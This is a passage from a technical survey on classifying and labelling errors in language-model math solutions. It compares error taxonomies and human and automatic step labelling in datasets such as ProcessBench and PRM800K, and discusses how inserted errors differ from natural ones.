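| Sun and colleagues, 39 | Miscalculation in algebra, equations or simplification | Lack of logical reasoning; wrongly applied formulas | Assumptions in place of analysis | Misunderstood requirements; misinterpreted conditions | Neglected constraints; unexamined boundary cases; missed solutions |
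| Yoshida and colleagues, 21 | Numerical calculation; algebra; miscounting | Conclusion that does not follow; misapplied formula | Theorem used without its conditions; invented condition | Misread figure; misinterpreted condition | Ignored condition |

The schemes agree on calculation slips but classify other mistakes differently. The egg solution leaves out a constraint, which is a completeness error in ProcessBench. Yoshida and colleagues put it under misunderstanding the problem. The nearest label in FG-PRM is context inconsistency, because an answer of 157 conflicts with "at least 200", although the solution doesn't misquote the problem.

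The word "logic" is used no more consistently. Li and colleagues use it only for contradictions with an earlier step, so their six categories have no obvious place for a conclusion that contradicts nothing but does not follow, such as divisibility by 24. Ding and colleagues call the mistake in the shelf of books problem a "logic error", though someone else might call it a misread question. If a model assumes something that the problem never stated, ProcessBench counts it as a logic error, while Yoshida and colleagues count it as an error in problem understanding.

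The taxonomies also classify errors of mathematical knowledge differently. Yoshida and colleagues have a separate group for them, where the cosine slip would probably count as a misremembered formula. In FG-PRM it would be a factual inconsistency, like the Sydney error. Ding and colleagues have no category for false mathematical facts, probably because word problems about books and push-ups rarely require recalling mathematical facts.

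### How often each kind occurs

The 2024 counts by Ding and colleagues are now out of date. Of 28 errors on SVAMP, 10 were in comprehension, 8 in logic, 6 in calculation and 4 in formulas. Of 42 errors on GSM8K, 14 were in comprehension, 17 in logic, 8 in calculation and 3 in formulas. Comprehension and logic together account for 64.3% of the SVAMP errors and 73.8% of the GSM8K errors, so calculation was already the smaller problem for small models on easy questions. Ding and colleagues do not name the model beside these counts, but the totals fit Mistral-7B with their own prompting method, which scored 72.4% and 59.2% on samples of 100 problems from each set. If so, the counts show only the mistakes that their method did not prevent. The samples are also so small that moving one SVAMP error to another category changes each category's share by 3.6 points.

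Sun and colleagues have far more data, and their results cover models of very different strength. The table gives each kind of mistake as a percentage of all the labels a model received, for three OpenAI models. The miscalculation row combines their separate groups for algebra, equation solving and simplification.

| Kind of mistake | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood requirements | 11.9% | 10.3% | 4.8% |
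| Miscalculation | 19.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Formula or concept applied wrongly | 5.3% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Boundary conditions not analysed | 1.2% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Some possible solutions missed | 2.8% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| All labels (approximate number) | 91,400 | 58,000 | 35,200 |

As models improve, miscalculation and misunderstanding make up a smaller share of their errors, and unexamined boundary cases make up a larger one. The number of boundary-condition labels also rises, from 1,087 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 2,326 for o1-mini, even though o1-mini had well under half as many labels overall. Sun and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo makes no such errors, but their table puts these errors at 1.2% of its labels. Part of the shift may come from GPT-4o's explanations, because "did not consider the boundary cases" is easy to write when GPT-4o cannot identify exactly what is wrong with a sophisticated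 solution.

Size has a similar effect. Misunderstood requirements account for 13.6% of the labels for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.6% for the 405-billion-parameter version.

Yoshida and colleagues found no dominant kind of mistake in the 583 solutions by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The class counts add up to 634 because one solution can belong to several classes.

| Group | Labels | Largest classes |
|---|---|---|
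| Logic and reasoning | 230 | Theorem used without its conditions or with its conclusion mishandled (77); conclusion that does not follow (57); wrong choice among candidate answers (38) |
| Problem understanding | 185 | Misread figure, table or graph (69); ignored condition (53); invented condition (31) |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 | Numerical calculation (61); algebra (39); miscounting (31) |
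| Mathematical knowledge | 32 | Misremembered theorem or formula (19); confused concepts (13) |
| Others | 52 | Correct conclusion copied wrongly into the final answer (37); no real error (15) |

Ignored and misread conditions, faulty logic and faulty algebra are all frequent here. Knowledge errors are rare, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct more often used a real theorem where it did not apply than misremembered one. In the 15 solutions with no real error, either a correct answer was marked wrong or the reference answer was incorrect.

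Yoshida and colleagues think that other models of similar size make the same frequent mistakes, but their evidence is indirect. They wrote a prompt with five checks aimed at the common classes, such as whether the solver has used every condition and confirmed that each theorem applies, and tested it on 4,300 MATH problems. Wrong answers fell by about 3% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 2% for Gemma-2-27B and 36% for Qwen3-32B. But a vaguer prompt, which only asked for valid logic and a correct reading of the problem, achieved most of the improvement for Qwen3-32B. Nobody classified the three models' remaining mistakes, and a model can benefit from being told to check its conditions without having the same distribution of errors as Llama.

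### Why the percentages are not comparable

The 36% figure for comprehension errors on SVAMP and the 29% figure for problem-understanding labels on MATH both concern misreading but have almost nothing else in common, so comparing them doesn't show that models now read a little better.

The counts use different problem sets. Of the 185 problem-understanding labels in the newer count, 69 are for misread figures. Without them, the group would drop to 116 labels, below arithmetic and algebra. MATH stores its diagrams as drawing code, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reads only text, so these mistakes depend heavily on how the problem set presents geometry. Geometry problems accounted for 124 of the 583 wrong solutions and algebra problems for only 41, although the MATH test set has more than twice as many algebra problems. On SVAMP, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o's errors often came from ambiguous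 wording in the problems, so some "misreadings" may be the question writer's fault.

The denominators differ too. Ding and colleagues gave each error one label, so their percentages are shares of errors. Yoshida and colleagues report that arithmetic and algebra errors are 23.2% of all reasoning errors, but this is 135 labels divided by 583 problems. As a share of the 634 labels, it is 21.3%. The tables by Sun and colleagues total about 1.4 million labels, more than four for each wrong solution, although the prompt asked GPT-4o for fewer than four causes. A model that lists many causes will inflate the counts of vague ones such as "lack of verification", which fit nearly any wrong solution.

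Which type of mistake is most frequent depends on how finely the categories are divided. Yoshida and colleagues used 21 categories, and misused theorems received the most labels, with 77. If they had merged numerical calculation and algebra into one category, it would have come first with 100.

Language models can be unreliable at classifying errors. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o solutions with a single error and asked it ten times to choose among nine fixed types, including calculation, unit conversion, hallucination and missing steps. GPT-4o was right 35.65% of the time, and its answers for the same solution often changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 27.45% of the time. With the adaptive method, accuracy was 83.33% for GPT-4o and 74.57% for Claude. Sun and colleagues conclude that fixed categories are too vague.

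That may be true, but the test put the fixed categories at a disadvantage. The prompt left out the correct answer, which GPT-4o was given when it explained errors for the adaptive method. One of the prompt's three worked examples is also doubtful. In a problem about vacuum cleaner sales, the solution multiplies every term of an equation by 6 except one, which it multiplies by 2. The example labels this algebra mistake a hallucination. A count from a classifier with a prompt like this one would be almost worthless, however large the sample.

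Finally, most of the counts include only solutions with a wrong final answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, and Yoshida and colleagues and Singha Roy and colleagues make the same selection. These three studies would therefore have missed the mistakes in a solution printed by Li and colleagues, which computes the surface area of a box with edges 5, 7 and 11. It gives 2 × 5 × 7 as 74, reaches 338, rewrites the sum incorrectly, and then states the correct answer of 334. ProcessBench suggests that such hidden errors are common on hard problems, since over half of the correct answers on Omni-MATH came with a wrong step. Nobody knows whether hidden errors have the same mix of types as the errors that lead to wrong answers. They may well include a larger share of missing justifications, because a solver can skip a proof and still reach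 the right number.

### Natural proportions and the equal mix

FG-PRM's inserted errors are divided equally among the six kinds, so each makes up about 17%. Its natural errors don't show how often ChatGPT makes each kind either, because Li and colleagues selected them by kind. For each kind, they collected 50 ChatGPT solutions to MATH problems, all containing at least one error of that kind. Five experts labelled the steps and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the set can be used to test detection of each kind.

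The equal mix looks wrong in several places when compared with the 634 labels for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Calculation is close, at 17% of the mix and 21% of the labels. But factual inconsistency is also 17% of the mix, while the nearest natural group, mathematical knowledge, is 5% of the labels. Fabrication has no class of its own among the 21. Instruction inconsistency, such as giving 0.25 when the problem requires a fraction, is hard to find in natural data. Sun and colleagues have a group for misunderstanding the expected answer format. It is empty for GPT-4o and o1-mini, but the study's filter had removed many answers that were wrong only in form.

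FG-PRM has a bigger gap in the other direction, with no category specifically for misused theorems or ignored conditions, which together make up 130 of the 634 labels, about a fifth. Adding these categories is harder than changing a percentage in a script, because ignoring a condition often doesn't produce a false sentence that could be inserted.

A designer who wants realistic proportions of error types would also have to choose which model's errors to copy. A mix based on GPT-3.5-turbo would contain about twice as much miscalculation as one based on o1-mini and less than a fifth as many neglected boundary cases. Even the 2026 count describes a model from 2024, and none of these studies counted error types on Olympiad-level problems.

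## How experts and automatic methods label mistakes in model-written solutions

Unlike inserted errors, whose locations are already known, natural errors have to be found by a person who reads the solution or a program that estimates where it went wrong. People and programs both mislabel some steps, and most labelling projects also leave out some kinds of solution.

### Convincing wrong answers

All 75,000 solutions in PRM800K come from one model, which Lightman and colleagues adapted from GPT-4. Paid labellers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. The labelling instructions define a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to check. A positive step also moves the solution forward. Every other step is negative, so the negative label covers unreasonable steps as well as false ones.

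Lightman and colleagues also use the neutral label for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. A neutral label can therefore mean "harmless" or "slightly suspicious", and anyone training on the data has to decide how to treat it. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as correct, and Zheng and colleagues also counted them as correct when they trained their own PRM on the data.

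One problem in the dataset asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The model's solution has 16 steps. The first two state a plan, and the labeller rated both neutral. The third claims that 200,000 = 2⁹ · 5⁴, and the labeller rated it negative because the correct factorization is 2⁶ · 5⁵. The labeller also rated four other versions of the third step that the model had proposed, one of which contained the same mistake with more working.

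The labels end there. The next eleven steps are correct, and most of them factorise 20!, which doesn't depend on the third step. The last two steps use the false factorisation and arrive at 320,000, which can't be a common factor because it is larger than one of the two numbers.

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error for two reasons. First, they wanted a fair comparison with a verifier trained only on final answers. For a wrong solution, both verifiers learn that there is a mistake somewhere, and step labels up to the first error add only its location. Labels on later steps would have given the step-trained verifier a larger advantage. Second, they wanted to limit the labelling work. Without an answer to check, a person has to find a mistake before calling a solution wrong, so labelling up to the first one takes no extra work.

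In a more thorough first phase, labellers rated several alternatives at every step and could write their own if all the alternatives were bad. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. This phase supplied only about 5% of the data.

The second phase concentrated on solutions with wrong answers that the current PRM rated highly. Because of this selection, only 13.2% of second-phase solutions end correctly, compared with 85.1% in the first phase. The phase ran in ten rounds, and Lightman and colleagues retrained the PRM on the new labels between rounds. PRM800K therefore consists mostly of mistakes that a 2023 verifier rated highly. These are useful negative examples but a poor guide to how often models make each kind of mistake. Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step are especially scarce.

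The data are also a poor test of whether a verifier can locate errors. Second-phase solutions stop at the first error, so a verifier could guess the error's position from where the text ends. Zheng and colleagues count only 90 complete solutions in the PRM800K test data that are suitable for such a test.

### Agreement on simple arithmetic

People agree almost perfectly about mistakes when the mathematics is simple enough. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset built from solutions by Google's PaLM 2. One of its five tasks is multi-step arithmetic, with 300 solutions of about five steps each. At least three non-experts read each solution, stopped at the first mistake, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Their agreement on the arithmetic was 0.984 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect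 agreement and 0 is chance.

That figure is weak evidence about harder mathematics, because Tyen and colleagues chose tasks whose mistakes would be unambiguous. Even so, at least 17 of the 300 arithmetic solutions have a wrong final answer but no marked mistake, since PaLM 2 got the answer wrong in 255 and the labellers marked a mistake in only 238. The answer check required an exact match, so some of these answers may be correct but in an unexpected format. The labellers may also have missed some slips.

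GPT-4 located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in at most 44% of the arithmetic solutions in BIG-Bench Mistake. Newer reasoning models do better on the benchmark, according to *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026).

### Experts on competition problems

ProcessBench is the main test of step verifiers on natural errors. Zheng and colleagues built it in five stages:

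1. They had the twelve open models, which have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, solve test problems from the four sets.
2. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct re-divide the solutions into steps. This model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed.
3. They sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three sets.
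4. Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics, who had passed an examination and taken a tutorial, each marked the earliest wrong step or reported that there was none.
5. If the three did not all agree, a fourth and then a fifth expert joined until three had given the same result. If that never happened, Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution.

They discarded about 30% of the solutions in this way and kept 3,400. They also dropped the fewer than 1% of solutions in which the experts found no mistake but the final answer was wrong. This rule would also have removed most of the 17 unusual arithmetic solutions in BIG-Bench Mistake.

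Not all twelve models contributed to every set. A software bug removed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from the MATH set, and Zheng and colleagues left the weaker models out of the two Olympiad-level sets. Differences between the sets therefore come from the models as well as the problems.

The experts received the reference solutions because, without them, they became hesitant, slow and less accurate on problems they were unsure how to solve. By contrast, Lightman and colleagues had given PRM800K labellers the correct final answer but withheld worked solutions, to avoid biasing them towards one method. A reference solution can help an expert spot a mistake more quickly, but may also make them too suspicious of an unusual method that works.

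The next table shows how many experts it took to reach agreement on the solutions that survived.

| Problem set | With an error: first three agreed | With an error: three of four | With an error: three of five | Error-free: first three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
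| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

Experts agree less as the problems get harder, and they always agree less on solutions with an error than on error-free ones. Part of that gap arises because they must also agree on which step contains the first error, which could be any of the nine steps in a nine-step solution. Two experts who both reject a solution but mark neighbouring steps count as disagreeing.

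In ProcessBench, at least one expert disagreed with the official label on more than half of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions. Across the whole benchmark, the first three experts agreed with each other on about 66% of the solutions that ProcessBench kept. It kept only about 70% of the solutions that experts labelled, so the first three agreed on a little under half of the total.

The share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step, which rises from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH, also excludes disputed solutions. At least one expert usually saw a flaw in a disputed solution with a right answer, so the share with something questionable in them is probably higher.

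### Proofs by stronger models

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues prioritized problems with no short answer to check. They took 80 problems from ten competitions, 39 of them from shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem without web search or code. After removing garbled solutions and those with a few long, dense steps, they had 200 solutions.

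Fifty-two annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, graded the solutions. They had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, or 510 hours for all 200. Each solution went through three rounds of review to resolve disagreements.

A step counts as correct only if its calculations are right and it follows from the problem and from earlier correct steps. If it uses a theorem, the annotator has to check that the theorem's conditions hold. If a solution handles a second case only "by a similar argument", the annotator has to verify that the argument works for that case.

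The annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong. This number includes steps that depend on an earlier wrong one, so it is not a count of separate mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

Letting annotators use language models may make the labels slightly less reliable, since an annotator who relies on a model could miss the same errors the model misses. The review rounds reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

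### Monte Carlo labels

A program can label steps without understanding them if it knows the final answer. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) made this approach popular. For each step, a language model called the completer receives the problem and the solution up to that step, and finishes the solution N times. *Math-Shepherd* uses N = 8. If k of the completions reach the known answer, the step gets one of two labels:

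- the soft label is k / N
- the hard label is 1 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

"Monte Carlo" refers to estimating a probability by repeated random sampling. An invented example uses the counting problem from the first section, whose answer is 33. Two solutions begin with the same correct step, that there are 25 multiples of 4, and the program labels their second steps.

| Second step | True? | What the eight completions do | Soft label | Hard label |
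|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are 17 multiples of 6 | No | Two recount, find 16 and reach 33; six do not | 0.25 | 1 |
| There are 16 multiples of 6 | Yes | All eight forget the multiples of 12 and answer 41 | 0 | 0 |

Both labels rank the false step above the true one because the completer sometimes corrects the false step, and it makes mistakes after the true one.

A completer can sometimes reach the right answer without correcting a false step. One inserted error from FG-PRM misquotes a polynomial in a way that makes no difference when x = −1, the only value the problem uses. A completer that calculates perfectly would reach the right answer every time, so the step would get the highest possible score.

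How often hard labels are wrong depends on how good the completer is. If it reaches the right answer with probability p from a given step, the chance that all N completions fail is (1 − p)^N. With N = 8, this is 0.4% when p is 0.5, 10% when p is 0.25, and 43% when p is 0.1. So if the completer succeeds one time in ten from a correct step, hard labels mark 43% of such steps as wrong. If it also reaches the right answer one time in ten from a wrong step, hard labels mark 57% of those as correct.

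More completions help with only one of these failures. With N = 32 and p = 0.1, only 3% of the correct steps get a 0, but 97% of the wrong steps get a 1. Soft labels avoid the jump from 0 to 1, but they still give the same score to a correct step in a hard problem and a repairable mistake in an easier one. Pandit and colleagues point out more generally that such labels measure whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct.

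Zheng and colleagues object that the labels depend heavily on the model that writes the completions, so they may not fit steps written by other models. They also argue that models often reach right answers through wrong steps, so a completion with the right answer is weak evidence that the steps before it were sound, especially on hard problems.

One remedy is to judge a step by how it changes the chance of success. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, estimate how often the completer succeeds from the bare problem, and mark a step as wrong only if the completer does worse after it. If the completer solves a problem one time in ten, a step that leaves it a one-in-ten chance is therefore not marked as wrong.

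But their method introduces other errors. To save computation, it checks steps in order of how much the model's uncertainty about its own words rises, starting with the largest rise, and stops when a step falls below the threshold. It labels all earlier steps in the solution correct, and that step and all later ones wrong. If the model confidently made an earlier mistake, the method labels that mistake correct. In the 20! solution, even if the method accurately detected the false factorisation, it would label eleven correct steps wrong.

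Han and colleagues also assume that a solution with the right answer contains no mistakes, and label all its steps correct. On MATH problems, which they also use, the ProcessBench experts found a wrong step in 18.8% of right-answer solutions. Han and colleagues use different models, so their rate may differ. They also select the right-answer solutions about which the model was least certain, and these may contain more mistakes than usual.

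A hand check in software gives some idea of how noisy automatic labels are. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM for models that write software tests, using Monte Carlo scores to label the steps. People inspected 450 step labels in a separate evaluation set and corrected 46, or about 10%. The rate in mathematics could be quite different, particularly on problems that the completer rarely solves.

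Monte Carlo methods label mistakes that a model really made, in its own words, but the label may be wrong or attached to the wrong step. Labels for inserted errors are nearly certain, although the mistakes are artificial.

### Labels from judges and proof checkers

Other automatic methods judge the steps directly instead of sampling what follows. A strong language model can read a solution and label each step. As Han and colleagues point out, this takes a lot of computation on a large dataset, and the labels include the judge's errors. Mistakes that the judge tends to miss will be labeled as correct steps in the training data.

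*LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify. If Lean accepts every line, all the steps get the label "correct". If a line fails, a further stage assigns a type of error. In one example, the problem requires a number n larger than an arbitrary N, and the solution uses n = 1. Lean rejects the step meant to justify this choice, and the label is right.

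In another example, the label is wrong. A step uses the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean translation refers to the theorem in a form that the installed library does not accept. Lean correctly rejects the line, and the sound step gets the label "theorem misapplication" because of the translation error.

### What happens to disputed cases

Zheng and colleagues probably did not discard a random 30% of their solutions. They acknowledge that the discarded solutions may involve especially hard problems. The discard rule also favours errors that are easy to locate. Three experts will usually mark the same line for an arithmetic slip. But if a solution makes an assumption in step 2, uses it in step 4 and needs it to be true in step 6, careful experts could mark any of the three steps.

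A simple invented model illustrates how strong this effect could be. Suppose half of all erroneous solutions have a clear error, which each expert places in the same step with probability 0.9. In the other half, each expert picks the most popular step with probability 0.5, and the remaining votes scatter across other steps. At least three of five experts then agree on about 99% of the clear errors and 50% of the unclear ones. Discarding the solutions without such agreement raises the share of clear errors from half to about two thirds.

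Some disagreements over labels may come from different standards for what counts as an error, rather than different readings of the solution. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while the labels in *LeanPRM* mark the first unjustified step, even if that step is true. Two experts who followed these standards would disagree about some solutions. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its verifier's weaker results on ProcessBench, because the verifier flagged a step before the officially labeled one more often as training went on (158 times at an early checkpoint and 379 times at a later one). This explanation has not been tested, which would require an audit of those flags.

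PRM800K also leaves out disputed cases, but less visibly. Lightman and colleagues collected about 1.09 million labels on 101,599 solutions and trained on about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They removed the solutions used for quality control and any steps that a labeller could not finish labelling, which could happen because a problem was taking too long or the instructions were unclear. BIG-Bench Mistake uses tasks that rarely produce disputes. Hard2Verify resolves disputes through review and keeps the solutions, so it probably retains more unclear errors, but the final label may depend on the reviewers.

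Discarding solutions on which experts disagree probably makes natural errors in a test like ProcessBench look more like inserted errors than they are. An inserted error has one known location, and the natural errors kept after experts vote are the ones most like it in this respect. A verifier trained on corrupted solutions may do worse on the discarded 30%, but ProcessBench cannot measure this because those solutions have no agreed label.

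## What follows the first mistake in natural and in corrupted solutions

Suppose a program corrupts step 2 of the counting solution so that it gives 17 multiples of 6 instead of 16. The table shows steps 3 and 4 under each way of treating the tail.

| Treatment of the tail | Step 3 | Step 4 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old steps | 8 multiples of 12 | 25 + 16 − 8 = 33 | 33 (correct) |
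| Cut the solution after the error | – | – | None |
| Write new steps | 8 multiples of 12 | 25 + 17 − 8 = 34 | 34 (wrong) |

### What each tail teaches

Keeping the old steps takes no extra work, but the solution then contradicts itself, with 17 multiples of 6 in step 2 and 16 in step 4 and no explanation for the change. A critic reads the whole solution before it answers, so it can find the error by comparing the two numbers, without counting the multiples. The correct final answer could also mislead a critic that solves the problem itself, gets 33, and passes the solution because the answers match.

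Rewriting the steps after the error removes the contradiction. Every later line then agrees with the 17, so the critic has to recount the multiples of 6, or solve the problem and work back from the wrong answer. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues had GPT-4o insert mathematical or logical errors into correct solutions and adjust the later steps to match. They consider the results more realistic than those in ROSCOE, where programs corrupt a step and leave the others unchanged. Chi and Wang get the same effect with their symbolic prover, which is safer because GPT-4o could make a second, unintended mistake while rewriting.

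Cutting the solution off at the error avoids both problems, but the error is then always in the last line, as it is in most of PRM800K's wrong solutions. A variant in *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) inserts one error in the first step, cuts the solution there, and has the model being trained write the rest, so only the error is artificial.

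The steps after the first mistake often make no difference to a process reward model (PRM), because step 4 is not part of its input when it scores step 2. If training uses labels only up to the first error, all three versions of the counting solution give the same two training examples, with step 1 labeled correct and step 2 labeled wrong. The later steps matter only if the developer also trains on them, or if the verifier reads the whole solution at once.

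Training on a kept tail requires a label for "25 + 16 − 8 = 33", which is true but does not follow from the text above it. Labeling it "correct" would train a PRM to ignore the contradiction, while labeling it "wrong" would train the PRM to compare each number with the earlier ones. PRMs may need the latter training. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) suggests that they give too little weight to the earlier text, and so accept steps that are sound in themselves but don't follow from what came before.

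No published study appears to have compared keeping the steps after an inserted error with rewriting them, using the same errors for both. Mukherjee and colleagues call their rewritten steps more realistic but did not compare them with the original steps, and their inserted errors were still easier to detect than natural ones. Chi and Wang trained only on solutions with recomputed steps, so their results cannot show how much the recomputing helped.

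### Inherited errors

A model that has written "17 multiples of 6" will usually use the 17 in later steps. Mukherjee and colleagues call the 17 a native error, because that step is wrong in itself. They call 25 + 17 − 8 = 34 an accumulation error, because the step is valid but depends on a false premise.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, used GPT-4 to classify the wrong steps that MetaMath-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, made on GSM8K and MATH problems. The classes were irrelevant steps, accumulation, calculation, logic and other. Accumulation was the most common class on both problem sets. Calculation and logic errors were about equally common on GSM8K, but logic errors were considerably more common on MATH.

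Accumulation is unsurprisingly the most common error type, because one mistake can produce many inherited errors. If the first error is equally likely to occur at any step of an n-step solution, an average of (n − 1) / 2 steps follow it. Erroneous MATH solutions in ProcessBench average 6.8 steps, so about 2.9 steps would follow the first error. If only half of these inherit the mistake, there are almost three inherited errors for every two first errors.

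The labels probably inflate the count too. Gao and colleagues used the Monte Carlo labels from the Math-Shepherd data. Step 3 of the counting solution is true, but it would get the label "wrong" if the completer never corrected the 17. GPT-4 had to explain these labels, so it would have had to find something wrong with step 3, and "accumulation" is the obvious choice. It was also poorly equipped to dispute the labels on harder problems, since without them it judged 85.1% of steps correctly on GSM8K but only 59.7% on MATH.

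Gao and colleagues write that a mistake in one step is likely to cause errors in all the later ones. That fits short word problems, where each line depends on the one before, but longer solutions often have independent parts. In the PRM800K solution about 20!, only two of the 13 steps after the false factorisation use it.

### Three ways to label the tail

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a step gives x = 2 when x should be 3, and the later algebra is valid but uses the wrong value. Projects label these later steps differently. The table applies three labeling conventions to the counting solution, with both versions of step 4.

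| Step | Judge only the first error | Mark everything after it wrong | Judge each step on its premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 25 multiples of 4 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2. There are 17 multiples of 6 | Wrong | Wrong | Native error |
| 3. There are 8 multiples of 12 | No label | Wrong | Correct |
| 4. 25 + 17 − 8 = 34 (rewritten tail) | No label | Wrong | Accumulation error |
| 4. 25 + 16 − 8 = 33 (kept tail) | No label | Wrong | Native error: contradicts step 2 |

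Judging only the first error, as ProcessBench and PRM800K do, avoids the dispute but gives no information about the rest of the solution.

*AutoPRM* (2024) marks every step after the first significant error wrong. A significant error is a step whose reasoning is incorrect, or one that makes the right solution unreachable unless the step is revised. This gives many more labels for the same human work, but some are false, such as the label "wrong" on the count of 8 multiples of 12. A PRM trained on such labels learns to keep its scores low after an error, so its score for the last step can serve as a score for the whole solution.

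*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses the same convention, but acknowledges that a later step need not depend on every earlier one. It argues that the choice does not affect the score of a whole solution in the ideal case. For example, if a solution's score is the product of its step scores and step 2 is the first mistake, a perfect verifier gives step 2 a score of 0, so the product is 0 regardless of the later scores. Real verifiers give less certain scores, so the choice can matter. With invented scores of 0.98, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.90, the product is 0.34. If the verifier has learned to give the last two steps 0.10 each, the product is 0.004.

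Judging each step on its premises is more precise but takes more work. Mukherjee and colleagues define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader can verify it. The premises of 25 + 17 − 8 = 34 are steps 1, 2 and 3. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model lists the premises of each step.
2. A model checks the mathematics of the step in isolation, and then checks whether the step is consistent with its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
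3. A program follows the links and marks any sound step with a wrong premise as an accumulation error.

The test used wrong GSM8K solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with reference labels from OpenAI's o1-preview. The table shows the percentage of each kind of step that a verifier labelled correctly.

| Verifier | What it read | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
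| Llama-3.1-70B | All steps so far | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Premises it had identified | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | All steps so far | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | Premises it had identified | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

Without the links, both models missed nearly nine in ten accumulation errors. Much of the improvement on these errors comes from the program labeling them by following the links, so the model no longer has to detect them. The improvement on native errors is smaller, but it is better evidence that irrelevant text distracts a verifier. The sample is small, apparently 50 wrong solutions for each problem set.

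Mukherjee and colleagues care most about missing premises because they think an extra premise does not harm the check, but it can make the label wrong. Step 3 of the counting solution mentions step 2 but does not use its 17. If a model lists step 2 as a premise of step 3, the program will label step 3 an accumulation error. Such extra premises may be common, since on MATH problems GPT-4o found about 90% of the reference premises, but only about 69% of the premises it listed were in the reference.

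Projects that look at premises label inherited errors in different ways. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains PRMs without step labels, counts a step as an error if its result is false or does not follow from the steps it rests on. Under this rule, both versions of step 4 are errors, because 34 is false and 33 does not follow from 17. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, gives an inherited error the same type as the mistake it came from, so a single miscount adds several errors of that type to the total if several later steps use it.

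### Where first errors fall

Zheng and colleagues found that a large proportion of first errors in ProcessBench come early in the solution, in steps 1 to 4 on GSM8K and MATH and steps 2 to 6 on the two Olympiad-level sets (counting from 1, whereas ProcessBench counts from 0). The solutions are short enough that inserting errors at uniformly random steps would also put most of them in these ranges, so this finding doesn't show that uniform insertion puts errors too late. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the share that would fall in these ranges for an erroneous solution of average length.

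| Problem set | Average steps | Steps with many first errors | Share of a uniform draw in those steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 1–4 | 75% |
| MATH | 6.8 | 1–4 | 59% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 2–6 | 56% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 2–6 | 58% |

A "large proportion" in these steps is therefore close to what chance would give. The natural errors may still come slightly early, since the middle of the range from 2 to 6 is step 4, while an error placed uniformly at random among nine steps would fall at step 5 on average.

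Natural and inserted errors differ most clearly in the first step on Olympiad-level problems. Natural mistakes are less common there, probably because many solutions open by restating the problem or announcing a plan, which leaves little to get wrong. Choosing where to insert an error uniformly at random makes the first step as likely as any other. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* inserts every error in the first step, which also leaves the longest possible stretch of solution after the error.

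The position of an inserted error may matter less than one would expect. Wu and colleagues tried more complex ways of placing errors, but none made their models better at correcting mistakes. They were training models to repair errors, though, and the result could differ for a verifier that has to locate the first error.

### Solutions that correct themselves

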